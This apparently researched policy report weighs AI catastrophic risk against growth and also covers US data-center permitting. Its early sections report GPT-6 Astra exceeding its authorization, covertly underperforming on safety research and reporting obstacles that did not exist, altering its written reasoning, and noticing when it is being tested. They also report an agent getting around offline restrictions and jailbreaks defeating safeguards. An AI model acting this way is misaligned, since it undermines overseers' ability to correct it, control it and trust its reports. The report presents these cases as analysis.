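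Controlled tests can measure how often models exceed their authorization, but the results conflict on whether newer models do so less. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorized attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when researchers told Astra that anything they had not listed was off limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the opposite trend on a test the company built after the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because a developer can fix a failure it has seen without fixing similar behavior in a different setting.

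### Whether safeguards hold

Safeguards against misuse are improving, but they still fail. AISI's testers found a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, within minutes in one generation of models and after several hours in the next. They found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick models into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting through. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying, but a model that refuses most requests may still fail to stop a determined person.

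A company cannot control how people use an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

Safeguards against a model's own misbehavior depend on someone noticing it. In August 2026 OpenAI's staff found that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI tested this by taking identical code and changing only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list in the safety version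 and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

Open refusals explain little of the gap. The gap was still 5 percentage points when OpenAI left them out, and 4.7 when it also left out runs in which Astra decided in its written reasoning to hold back. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Ethical doubt was therefore associated with poor work, but this does not prove that the doubt caused it.

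OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits the simpler explanation that some safety research, such as training a model to evade a monitor, looks harmful. Marcus Williams, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, suggested that the model "thinks these tasks are sketchy but also doesn't want to explicitly refuse". The researcher Neel Nanda replied to a similar defense that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help.

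Overcaution is a much less alarming explanation than sabotage, but OpenAI's monitors generally failed to flag the behavior and might have missed sabotage too. The consequences could also be similar. If researchers ask one model to test another for dangerous behavior and the first holds back without telling them, the second will look safer than it is.

Other ways of checking models are also becoming less reliable. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Financial Express reported that in one set of tests Astra could alter that reasoning on request in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also mentions much more often that it may be in a test, according to Transformer. Its good behavior in tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. METR (2026) found that its capability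 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

Some safeguards have worked. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions meant to keep it offline during training. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company also dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. These cases suggest that failures will not always go unnoticed, but whether two and a half hours is fast enough depends on what an agent can do in that time.

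### The step to very large harm

No AI system has caused anything close to a catastrophe, and the evidence that one could is mostly argument. The Hugging Face attack slowed when many agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. To kill people on a large scale, a cyberattack would have to disable power, water or hospitals in many places for longer than operators could cope. A model that escaped human control would have to keep its access to computing power while people tried to shut it down. Researchers can test parts of these scenarios, but no experiment has covered one from beginning to end.

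Past frequencies are no help in estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires by counting them, but there are no AI catastrophes to count, and a few years without one are weak evidence of safety. Even if the risk were constant, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that it was below 1% a year. The risk also changes as the models change, so years of experience with models that could not solve Zero Energy would have been a poor guide to the ones that could. No record could ever include human extinction, because nobody would survive to write it down.

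Near misses can provide some of the evidence that a record of past disasters would, as they do in aviation, where serious accidents are rare. But estimating the probability of disaster from near misses requires knowing how often such incidents become disasters, and nobody knows that for AI.

### Surveys and forecasts

Researchers have therefore asked experts for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A separate group, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so these answers are not precise measurements, but they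 are decent evidence that many people who build AI do not consider the risk negligible.

Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will become transformative. Grace and colleagues got dates almost 70 years apart by asking about tasks and about occupations. More recent forecasts also concern different events:

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2047 |
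| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | AI can fully automate every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
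| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The Forecasting Research Institute published its medians in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The medians are conditional on the milestone arriving this century, so they exclude the possibility that it arrives later or never. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the models that solved Zero Energy came out.

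Earlier in 2026, Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel attributed this change of mind largely to how fast AI had advanced in mathematics, and expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. It is uncertain how well progress in mathematics predicts progress in other fields. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make many attempts and get a clear answer about each, but an experiment on a new training method takes time and money and may give ambiguous results. However, AI research also includes a lot of programming, which computers can partly check.

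The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. A government that accepted Erdil's view would still have reason to prepare for rapid change within three years.

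Forecasters have done poorly on some questions that have since been settled. AISI was wrong about Zero Energy despite having built it. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI also estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February, and newer models surpassed the earlier projections again. These errors are a reason to distrust confident predictions that hacking ability will improve slowly. They are weaker evidence about when full automation will arrive, and weaker still about catastrophe, because how fast an AI improves does not determine whether it is dangerous.

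### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative to policies built around catastrophic risk. They regard AI as a "normal" general-purpose technology, though not a harmless one. As a review in Jotwell explains, they distinguish between inventing a better model, building useful products on it, and getting those products widely used. Each step takes time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expected AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and advised policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion".

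The weak productivity figures so far fit this view of the economy. They don't refute the argument about misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without reorganizing a company first. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same capability. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match, yet they became mainly defensive because defenders had better access to their own systems and could find the flaws first.

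Resilience means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack, whoever or whatever carries it out. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend AI-assisted security testing to hospitals, schools and power grids, and pay people who find flaws. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. These measures target the practical steps between having information and making a weapon, so they would help even if AI makes no difference.

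Kapoor and Narayanan think strict limits on AI development could do real damage. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the basic methods for building AI are widely known and competitors can catch up within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, governments would need to license models and restrict open-weight releases, which would also block beneficial uses and expand government control over research. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking. A country that relied on limits might also neglect its defenses, and then suffer more when someone found a cheaper way to train models. Kapoor and Narayanan are still open to some early measures, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

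Derek Thompson, whose essay Narayanan and Kapoor were answering, agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's risks are abnormal because its capabilities can surprise even its developers. Zero Energy is a good example of such a surprise. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they may become unlike those of any earlier technology. The essay nevertheless supports some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions, on the grounds that slowing down would weaken defenses while adversaries improved their attacks.

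The 2026 results strengthen the case for resilience. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised taking unnecessary systems off the internet, fixing flaws within hours and keeping tested backups, none of which was new. TechRadar reported that two British government pilots used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in public systems. Even the Hugging Face incident began with a fairly ordinary security weakness, a shared service that did not isolate its users from one another.

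But defenses spread slowly too. If hospitals take years to adopt useful AI, they may also take years to adopt AI-assisted security, while attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has been bad at the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires. The Hugging Face attack is another problem for their view, because the agents acted inside a developer's own tests, before there was any product to adopt. Better defenses at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents, but OpenAI had the first opportunity to stop them.

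The few months by which open-weight models lag closed ones therefore matter more than Kapoor and Narayanan's argument implies, provided defenders use them. A four-month delay helps a power company a lot if it can find and fix its worst security flaws in that time, but a company that needs three years will remain exposed for most of that period even with the delay.

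## How growth and catastrophe are weighed against each other

Holding back a powerful model for a few months gives defenders time to fix their systems, but it also delays any gains in output from the model. To decide whether the delay is worthwhile, a government has to compare extra income with a chance of mass death. US agencies already make such comparisons for road safety and pollution, where they value a life at around $10 million. Economists who have applied the same method to AI reach conclusions ranging from stopping at once to speeding up, mostly because they differ on a few assumptions.

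### When to stop

The economist Charles Jones reduced the problem to a single choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability d of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from 1 to e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). If u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, society should choose the T that maximizes

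e^(−dT) × u(e^(gT)).

One more year of AI adds g × c to consumption. Multiplying that by u′(c), the well-being from one extra unit of consumption, gives the benefit. The cost is d × u(c), the chance of losing everything that life is worth. Society should therefore continue as long as d × u(c) is smaller than g × c × u′(c), which rearranges to

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / d.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones put it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. If g is 10% and d is 1%, then g/d is 10, and society should keep going until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

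How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, after consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% annual growth that takes 40 years, and the total risk over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

Curvature measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and it is 1 for log utility. If curvature is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. The value of a year of life becomes 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of its starting level, and it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%. Jones reported the same figures for both cases.

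If d is 2% instead of 1%, g/d falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should stop immediately whatever the curvature. The threshold for stopping immediately is a yearly risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Jones chose 10% growth, five times the long-run US rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. With the 0.68 percentage points that Aghion and Bunel expected AI to add, the threshold would be about 0.11%, or one in 900 a year.

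The risk a person would accept also depends on how much they consume. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same growth. Rich and poor people could therefore disagree about whether to continue with AI even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

### Longer lives

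AI that can raise growth to 10% a year might also cure diseases. In a second model, Jones assumed that society takes the whole extinction risk at once, when it adopts the AI, and then grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. The model gives the highest risk worth taking in two cases, one where the yearly death rate stays at 1% and one where it falls to 0.5%.

| Curvature | Best time to run AI if d = 1% | Total risk over that time | Highest one-time risk worth taking | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
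|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

For the last two columns of the first row, Jones used a curvature of 1.01. Longer lives make such a difference at higher curvatures because the ceiling on well-being limits the gains from extra consumption but not from extra years. With a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

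Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones gave them much more weight in the infinite-consumption case, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did not change lifespans. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

The longevity result is the best argument in these models for accepting a large risk, but it assumes that AI would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and that people can get this benefit only by taking the risk now. If a safer, specialized AI could find the same cures, or if ten years of safety research could make general AI less dangerous, taking the risk now would only bring the cures sooner. Jones acknowledged that waiting may be best while the risk can still be reduced. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*,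 a forum post, adds the option of a pause to the model. Its author corrected an error in the code in August 2025 and found that some pause was optimal in certain cases.

Jones also treated a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk.

### How much to spend on safety

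Society can also pay to make AI less dangerous. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

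That is what complete safety would be worth, but spending may not reduce the risk much. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that spending is a good idea. With all other inputs at their baseline values, optimal spending is zero when the ten-year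 risk is below about 0.24%.

The effectiveness of spending is the model's weakest input, since nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, roughly what the largest cloud companies are borrowing through AI bonds in 2026. It seems doubtful that safety researchers could use that much well any time soon. The model makes a better case for increasing government spending on safety than for any particular share of GDP, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact number.

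None of these results depends on counting future generations, though counting a future population as large as today's raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies doing much more to prevent catastrophes in general. They think arguments from the very long-term future go too far for a democratic government, because they would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

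### Waiting while the damage is uncertain

Daron Acemoglu, who made the lowest of the productivity forecasts, has also studied how fast industries should adopt a technology that might be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the industries that switched can't switch back.

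As years pass without a disaster, people have more reason to think that there won't be one. In the paper's example, the chance that the technology will lead to a disaster starts at 20%, and such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8% by Bayes' rule. An industry should switch to the new technology once the yearly gain from using it exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that the disaster strikes that year, times the chance of getting stuck, times the loss from being stuck. The least dangerous industries should switch first.

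In the example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption is slower in the second case partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster improvement also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

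The argument for patience rests on the assumption that people learn about the danger just by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, and acknowledged that early use might teach people about misuse or might itself add to the risk. If hospitals discover how AI fails only by using it, waiting 40 years teaches people much less than the model implies, and it would be better to try the technology in a few places first.

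In the model, the new technology also improves at the same rate however few industries use it, so slower adoption doesn't slow progress at the frontier. The paper's argument is therefore about diffusion and gives little direct support to pacing. The model can't be applied to growth as fast as Jones's 10%, because it requires the technology to improve more slowly than the model's 4% annual discount rate.

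Without intervention, companies adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media platform can profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms everyone else, so it may adopt AI early when it should wait. A single tax on AI use would slow all industries without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggested taxes that differ by industry or, if regulators don't know enough to set them, a temporary ban on AI use in the most dangerous industries and free choice in the rest.

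### How faster growth could lower the total risk

Stopping is safe in Jones's first model because all of the danger comes from running the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that stopping is unsafe if dangerous technologies already exist. A world that stopped all progress today would still have nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer viruses, and would face the risk from them every year.

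Suppose the yearly risk depends only on which technologies people have. The total risk is then the yearly risk at each stage of technology times the years spent at that stage, added up over all the stages. For example, if a dangerous stage carries a risk of 1% a year and lasts 50 years, the chance of disaster is 39%. Getting through it twice as fast lowers the chance to 22%, while staying in it forever makes disaster certain. Growth also makes people richer, and richer people give up more consumption for safety. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sums up this part of the argument, growth may raise the risk in any one year, but people live through fewer dangerous years before they can afford to spend heavily on safety.

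This argument works less well if developing a technology is itself the dangerous part, as when a laboratory builds an AI without knowing what it will do. In a set of slides on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk rise with the speed of progress raised to some power z. Going faster also shortens the time spent at each stage, so the total risk from each stage is proportional to

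speed^(z − 1).

If z is 1, speed has no direct effect on total risk, whereas if z is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's urn is an example of the first case. People draw inventions from the urn like balls, one of which may be fatal, and drawing faster only brings the fatal ball sooner. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, raised this comparison and a more worrying argument from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI.

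No one has measured z for AI, but there are reasons to think it is above 1. Researchers need time to study each model before the next one arrives, and power companies and hospitals need time to fix the flaws a new model can find. When models come out faster, more of that work is unfinished at any moment.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on good policy. They assumed that a planner responds to growing wealth by choosing the best level of safety. Their slides also give an example in which safety instead improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. In one version, technology grows as the square root of time, and the chance of long-run survival is about 14%. If technology grows slightly faster than in proportion to time, the chance falls to zero. A legislature that takes years to pass a safety law, however rich the country gets, resembles the fixed schedule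 more than the planner.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, added that if a transformative AI's values become fixed before anyone realizes that growth is raising the risk, people may never take the precautions that their wealth would have paid for.

The argument's biggest limitation for AI policy may be that it concerns technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version refers to a "sector-neutral acceleration", which would speed up vaccines and security software along with frontier models, so it doesn't show that speeding up frontier models alone would be safe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that if transformative AI is close, even a few years of favoring protective technologies over dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

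Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the safest growth rate is above zero and may well be high. It could still be lower than the rate at which frontier AI is advancing now. They also acknowledge that faster growth can raise the risk from development. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business essay, quotes that passage but took their paper as proof that caution should never mean slowing down.

### If the risk is a guess

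Jones called the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". This is a serious problem because, under log utility, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and never to start if it is 2%. A skeptic could reasonably say that the mathematics only makes a guess look precise.

The usual reply is that every policy implies a guess about the risk, and stating the guess at least lets other people dispute it. In Jones's first model, a government that expects 10% growth from AI and lets development continue is acting as if the yearly risk is below 1.7%, and one that stops development is acting as if it is higher. A government that spends nothing on safety is acting as if the ten-year risk is tiny or that spending would not reduce it.

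This reply holds for humanity's choice as a whole but is weaker for any one government. None of these models includes a rival country or company. A government that believes others would build the same AI anyway may continue even if it thinks the risk is well above 1.7%, because stopping alone would remove little of that risk.

The growth rate is also a guess, and it is linked to the guess about extinction risk. As Jones noted, AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. Someone who expects AI to add a tenth of a percentage point to growth probably also thinks extinction is very unlikely, but someone who expects 10% growth can't simply assume the same low risk.

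Jones's second model solves for the highest acceptable risk, which people can then compare with the evidence. With a curvature of 2 and no gain in lifespan, that limit is 4.9%, almost the same as the median answer of 5% in the survey by Grace and colleagues. But the mean answer was above 10%, and a planner who gives every respondent's answer equal weight should use the mean, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability. The mean risk is above the acceptable limit, unless AI also makes people live much longer.

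### Different triggers for different policies

Since the forecasts are so uncertain, a government might prefer rules that depend on them less. In April 2026 the research organization RAND published such a proposal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommended that officials act on different evidence in different areas:

- Safety and security rules should follow what models have demonstrably been able to do, even before release.
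- Help for workers should follow observed effects, such as job losses and falling wages.
- Support for research, infrastructure and talent should continue whatever the forecast.

The rule for safety has an advantage over Jones's calculation because officials can test a model's hacking ability but not the probability of extinction. The rule also has to work quickly. In early 2026 the RAND report described models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations alone, but by December two models had broken into Zero Energy. Tests can also miss an ability if a model holds back during the test, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research.

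Sarma and colleagues warned against trip wires that set off an automatic response, because it is hard to know in advance where to set the threshold and what the right response will be. AI had already passed many milestones without much change in policy. That history could equally support automatic rules, since officials who can reconsider at every milestone may keep deciding to wait.

Waiting for observed effects on jobs is risky for a different reason. Chen (2026) argued in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* that companies are likely to stop hiring before they lay people off, and jobs that were never created are hard to see in the statistics. Sarma and colleagues partly dealt with this by recommending that governments build up retraining programs and unemployment insurance in advance, then wait for the data before deciding to use them.

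The case for continuing to invest in infrastructure and talent is that both take years to develop, and that stopping and starting with every new forecast is expensive. This is persuasive for a transmission line or a training program for electricians, which will be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But the argument addresses only uncertainty about timing, and leaves open whether an investment still makes sense if AI is dangerous. That question matters for computing infrastructure, which Sarma and colleagues included, because developers can use it to build more capable models.

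Under Jones's rule, if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, extra growth is worth having only if it is more than six times the extra yearly risk of extinction. This gives a rough limit for the permitting act. The White House's economists thought the act could add up to half a percentage point to yearly growth, and even that would not be worth it if the act raised the yearly risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,200. Most of the act's projects are probably far below this limit, since a power line to a factory or a hospital has no obvious effect on frontier AI. A very large data center for a frontier developer might approach it, depending on how much the extra compute speeds up the developer's progress.

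A government could still let companies build data centers under every forecast if its safety rules applied to the finished centers. It could then restrict the most dangerous training if a test gave it reason to. But it would need the power to restrict a data center's use after the owners had borrowed billions of dollars to build it, when they and their lenders would have the most to lose. Without that power, a government that allowed building whatever the forecast would also be accepting whatever risk the extra compute brings.

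## Power plants, transmission lines and who pays for them

A large AI data center requires building the data center itself, the power plants that supply it, and the transmission lines that connect them. Different officials approve each project. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) lists the approvals and how long they take. Anthropic needs data centers for its own models, so it has an interest in faster approvals, but most of the paper's figures on delays come from outside researchers.

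### From an empty site to full power

A company first needs land where the local government will let it build. State and local zoning can take years and is among the most common reasons energy projects fail. Officials sometimes back projects despite local opposition. In May 2026, county commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, unanimously backed a 40,000-acre data center campus while residents screamed and booed, according to East Idaho News' *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s Congress under siege* (2026).

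Some projects then need a federal environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency has to study the environmental effects of a major decision, such as granting a permit, before making it. A data center on private land may not need a federal permit, but a pipeline or a transmission line across several states often does. Federal laws on air, water, endangered species and historic sites can add further steps.

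The data center also needs electricity, and the local grid may not have enough to spare. A new power plant must go through interconnection, the approval and physical work needed to connect a plant or large user to the grid. Engineers check whether existing lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades they would need. Anthropic put the typical wait for a new power plant at four to six years.

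Bringing power from far away requires a transmission line, which usually takes longest to build. State utility commissions have to approve the line, and a long one may need approval from several. The Grain Belt Express is a planned 804-mile, $11 billion line that would carry wind power from Kansas to Missouri, Illinois and Indiana. After more than a decade of delays, it was close to construction when Missouri's attorney general asked state regulators in July 2025 to reconsider their approval, according to Heatmap's *Site of Idaho’s Lava Ridge Wind Project May Be Used for SMRs* (2025).

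| Step | Typical time in the United States | Can construction start first? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and other land-use approval | Often several years | No |
| Federal environmental review, if the project needs one | One to two years by law, sometimes longer | No |
| New interstate transmission line | More than ten years from start to finish | Not on the line itself |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | Four to six years | Yes |
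| Transformers and circuit breakers from US factories | About three years | Yes, if the company orders early |
| Building a gigawatt-scale data center | Up to two years | |

These times overlap, because a company can apply for zoning, environmental permits and a grid connection at the same time and build while it waits for the connection. Suppose zoning and environmental review take two years each, construction takes two, and the connection takes five. If the company files every application on the same day, the building is ready after four years but gets full power only after five. Cutting the environmental review to one year would not help, because zoning would still take two years and the connection five. Cutting the connection to four years would bring full power a year sooner.

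Companies can run part of a data center before its grid connection is ready by putting generators on the site. This is called "behind-the-meter" power because the electricity does not pass through the utility's meter.

More recent figures show that some data centers get power much faster than the table suggests. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a large US data center typically takes 24 months from project approval to running chips, compared with 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. In Abilene, Texas, OpenAI got the first 147 megawatts of a data center running in 13 months. A megawatt is enough for several hundred homes.

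Carnegie's 24-month figure leaves out early land permitting, includes projects that use on-site power, and mostly reflects places with easy rules, such as Texas. A data center can also often buy power from existing plants, so it does not always have to wait for a new one. The figure is a good guide to what an experienced developer can do on a well-chosen site, but the longer times in the table better reflect how fast the whole grid can grow, which will matter more as companies use up the best sites. Anthropic expected US AI to need at least 50 gigawatts (50,000 megawatts) by 2028.

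### What a year of delay costs

Time to power is how long a planned data center waits for electricity. To measure its importance, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center and compared ten countries. The model includes chips, construction, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue over twelve years. In the model, a data center in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life.

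| Change | Value lost over the data center's life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

Electricity costs less than 5% of the data center's revenue, and far less than chips and other computing equipment, so its price matters less than one might expect. Once it is fully running, the data center earns nearly $200 million a month, so a one-year delay postpones about $2.4 billion in revenue. The owner eventually earns most of that money, but it is worth less when it arrives later, and the owner may be paying interest in the meantime. A developer that trains its own models also loses a year of computing power while its rivals improve their models.

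The results support the claim that speed matters most, but only for fairly long delays. A three-month delay costs less than a 50% rise in the price of electricity. The dollar figures depend on current prices for computing power and on much private information that Phillips-Robins and colleagues had to estimate. They trusted the general pattern more than any single number. That pattern puts the United States second of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, and a one-year delay would drop it to fifth.

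The model estimates a data center's value to its owner, which can differ greatly from its value to the country. If most firms are still working out how to use the AI they have, a year's delay at one data center may cost the economy little, even if it costs the owner half a billion dollars. Phillips-Robins and colleagues wanted democracies to have a larger share of the worldwide build-out, but were not asking for it to go faster overall.

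They advised governments not to spend public money on energy subsidies or tax cuts for data centers. If a company gains so much from an early start, a government that can offer one does not need to pay the company as well, and can ask it to cover more of the costs it imposes on the public.

### The 2026 permitting act

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on December 3, 2026, limits short environmental reviews to one year and full ones to two. National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) explains that these limits were already law. But an agency now needs the developer's consent to take longer, and the developer can go to court if the agency is late, according to Hunton's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* (2026). Penalties for late agencies include limits on travel, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting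 Reform Bill* (2026). After the review, agencies generally have 90 or 120 days to decide on the remaining permits.

The act also narrows the reviews. Agencies only have to consider the option of not building and alternatives that meet the developer's own goals. Many upgrades to power lines and gas pipelines along existing routes no longer need a NEPA review.

Opponents now have 150 days to sue over most environmental approvals, down from six years, according to Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026). To sue under NEPA, they must face direct harm and have already raised the objection in detailed comments. If they win, the court sends the review back to the agency, which has 180 days to fix it while construction continues.

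The shorter deadline for lawsuits may not save much time by itself, because opponents usually sue early and courts rarely stopped projects over NEPA alone. It helps more with financing, since lenders no longer have to worry about a lawsuit in the fifth year. The law firm Cox, Castle & Nicholson thought it more important that courts can no longer cancel an approval because of a faulty NEPA review. The firm expects opponents to rely more on the Endangered Species Act, which courts can still use to stop a project.

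The act expands the transmission powers of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sales and transmission between states. FERC can approve certain interstate lines when state permitting stalls (Contractor, *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*). It must also write rules by June 2027 for planning lines across whole regions.

To shorten the long wait for interconnection, the act requires FERC to combine interconnection with transmission planning, so that developers of new power plants pay a fixed fee per megawatt and know in advance where they can connect. FERC's rule is due in June 2028, and grid operators have until December 2028 to file their plans, so the wait for new power plants may not get much shorter before 2029.

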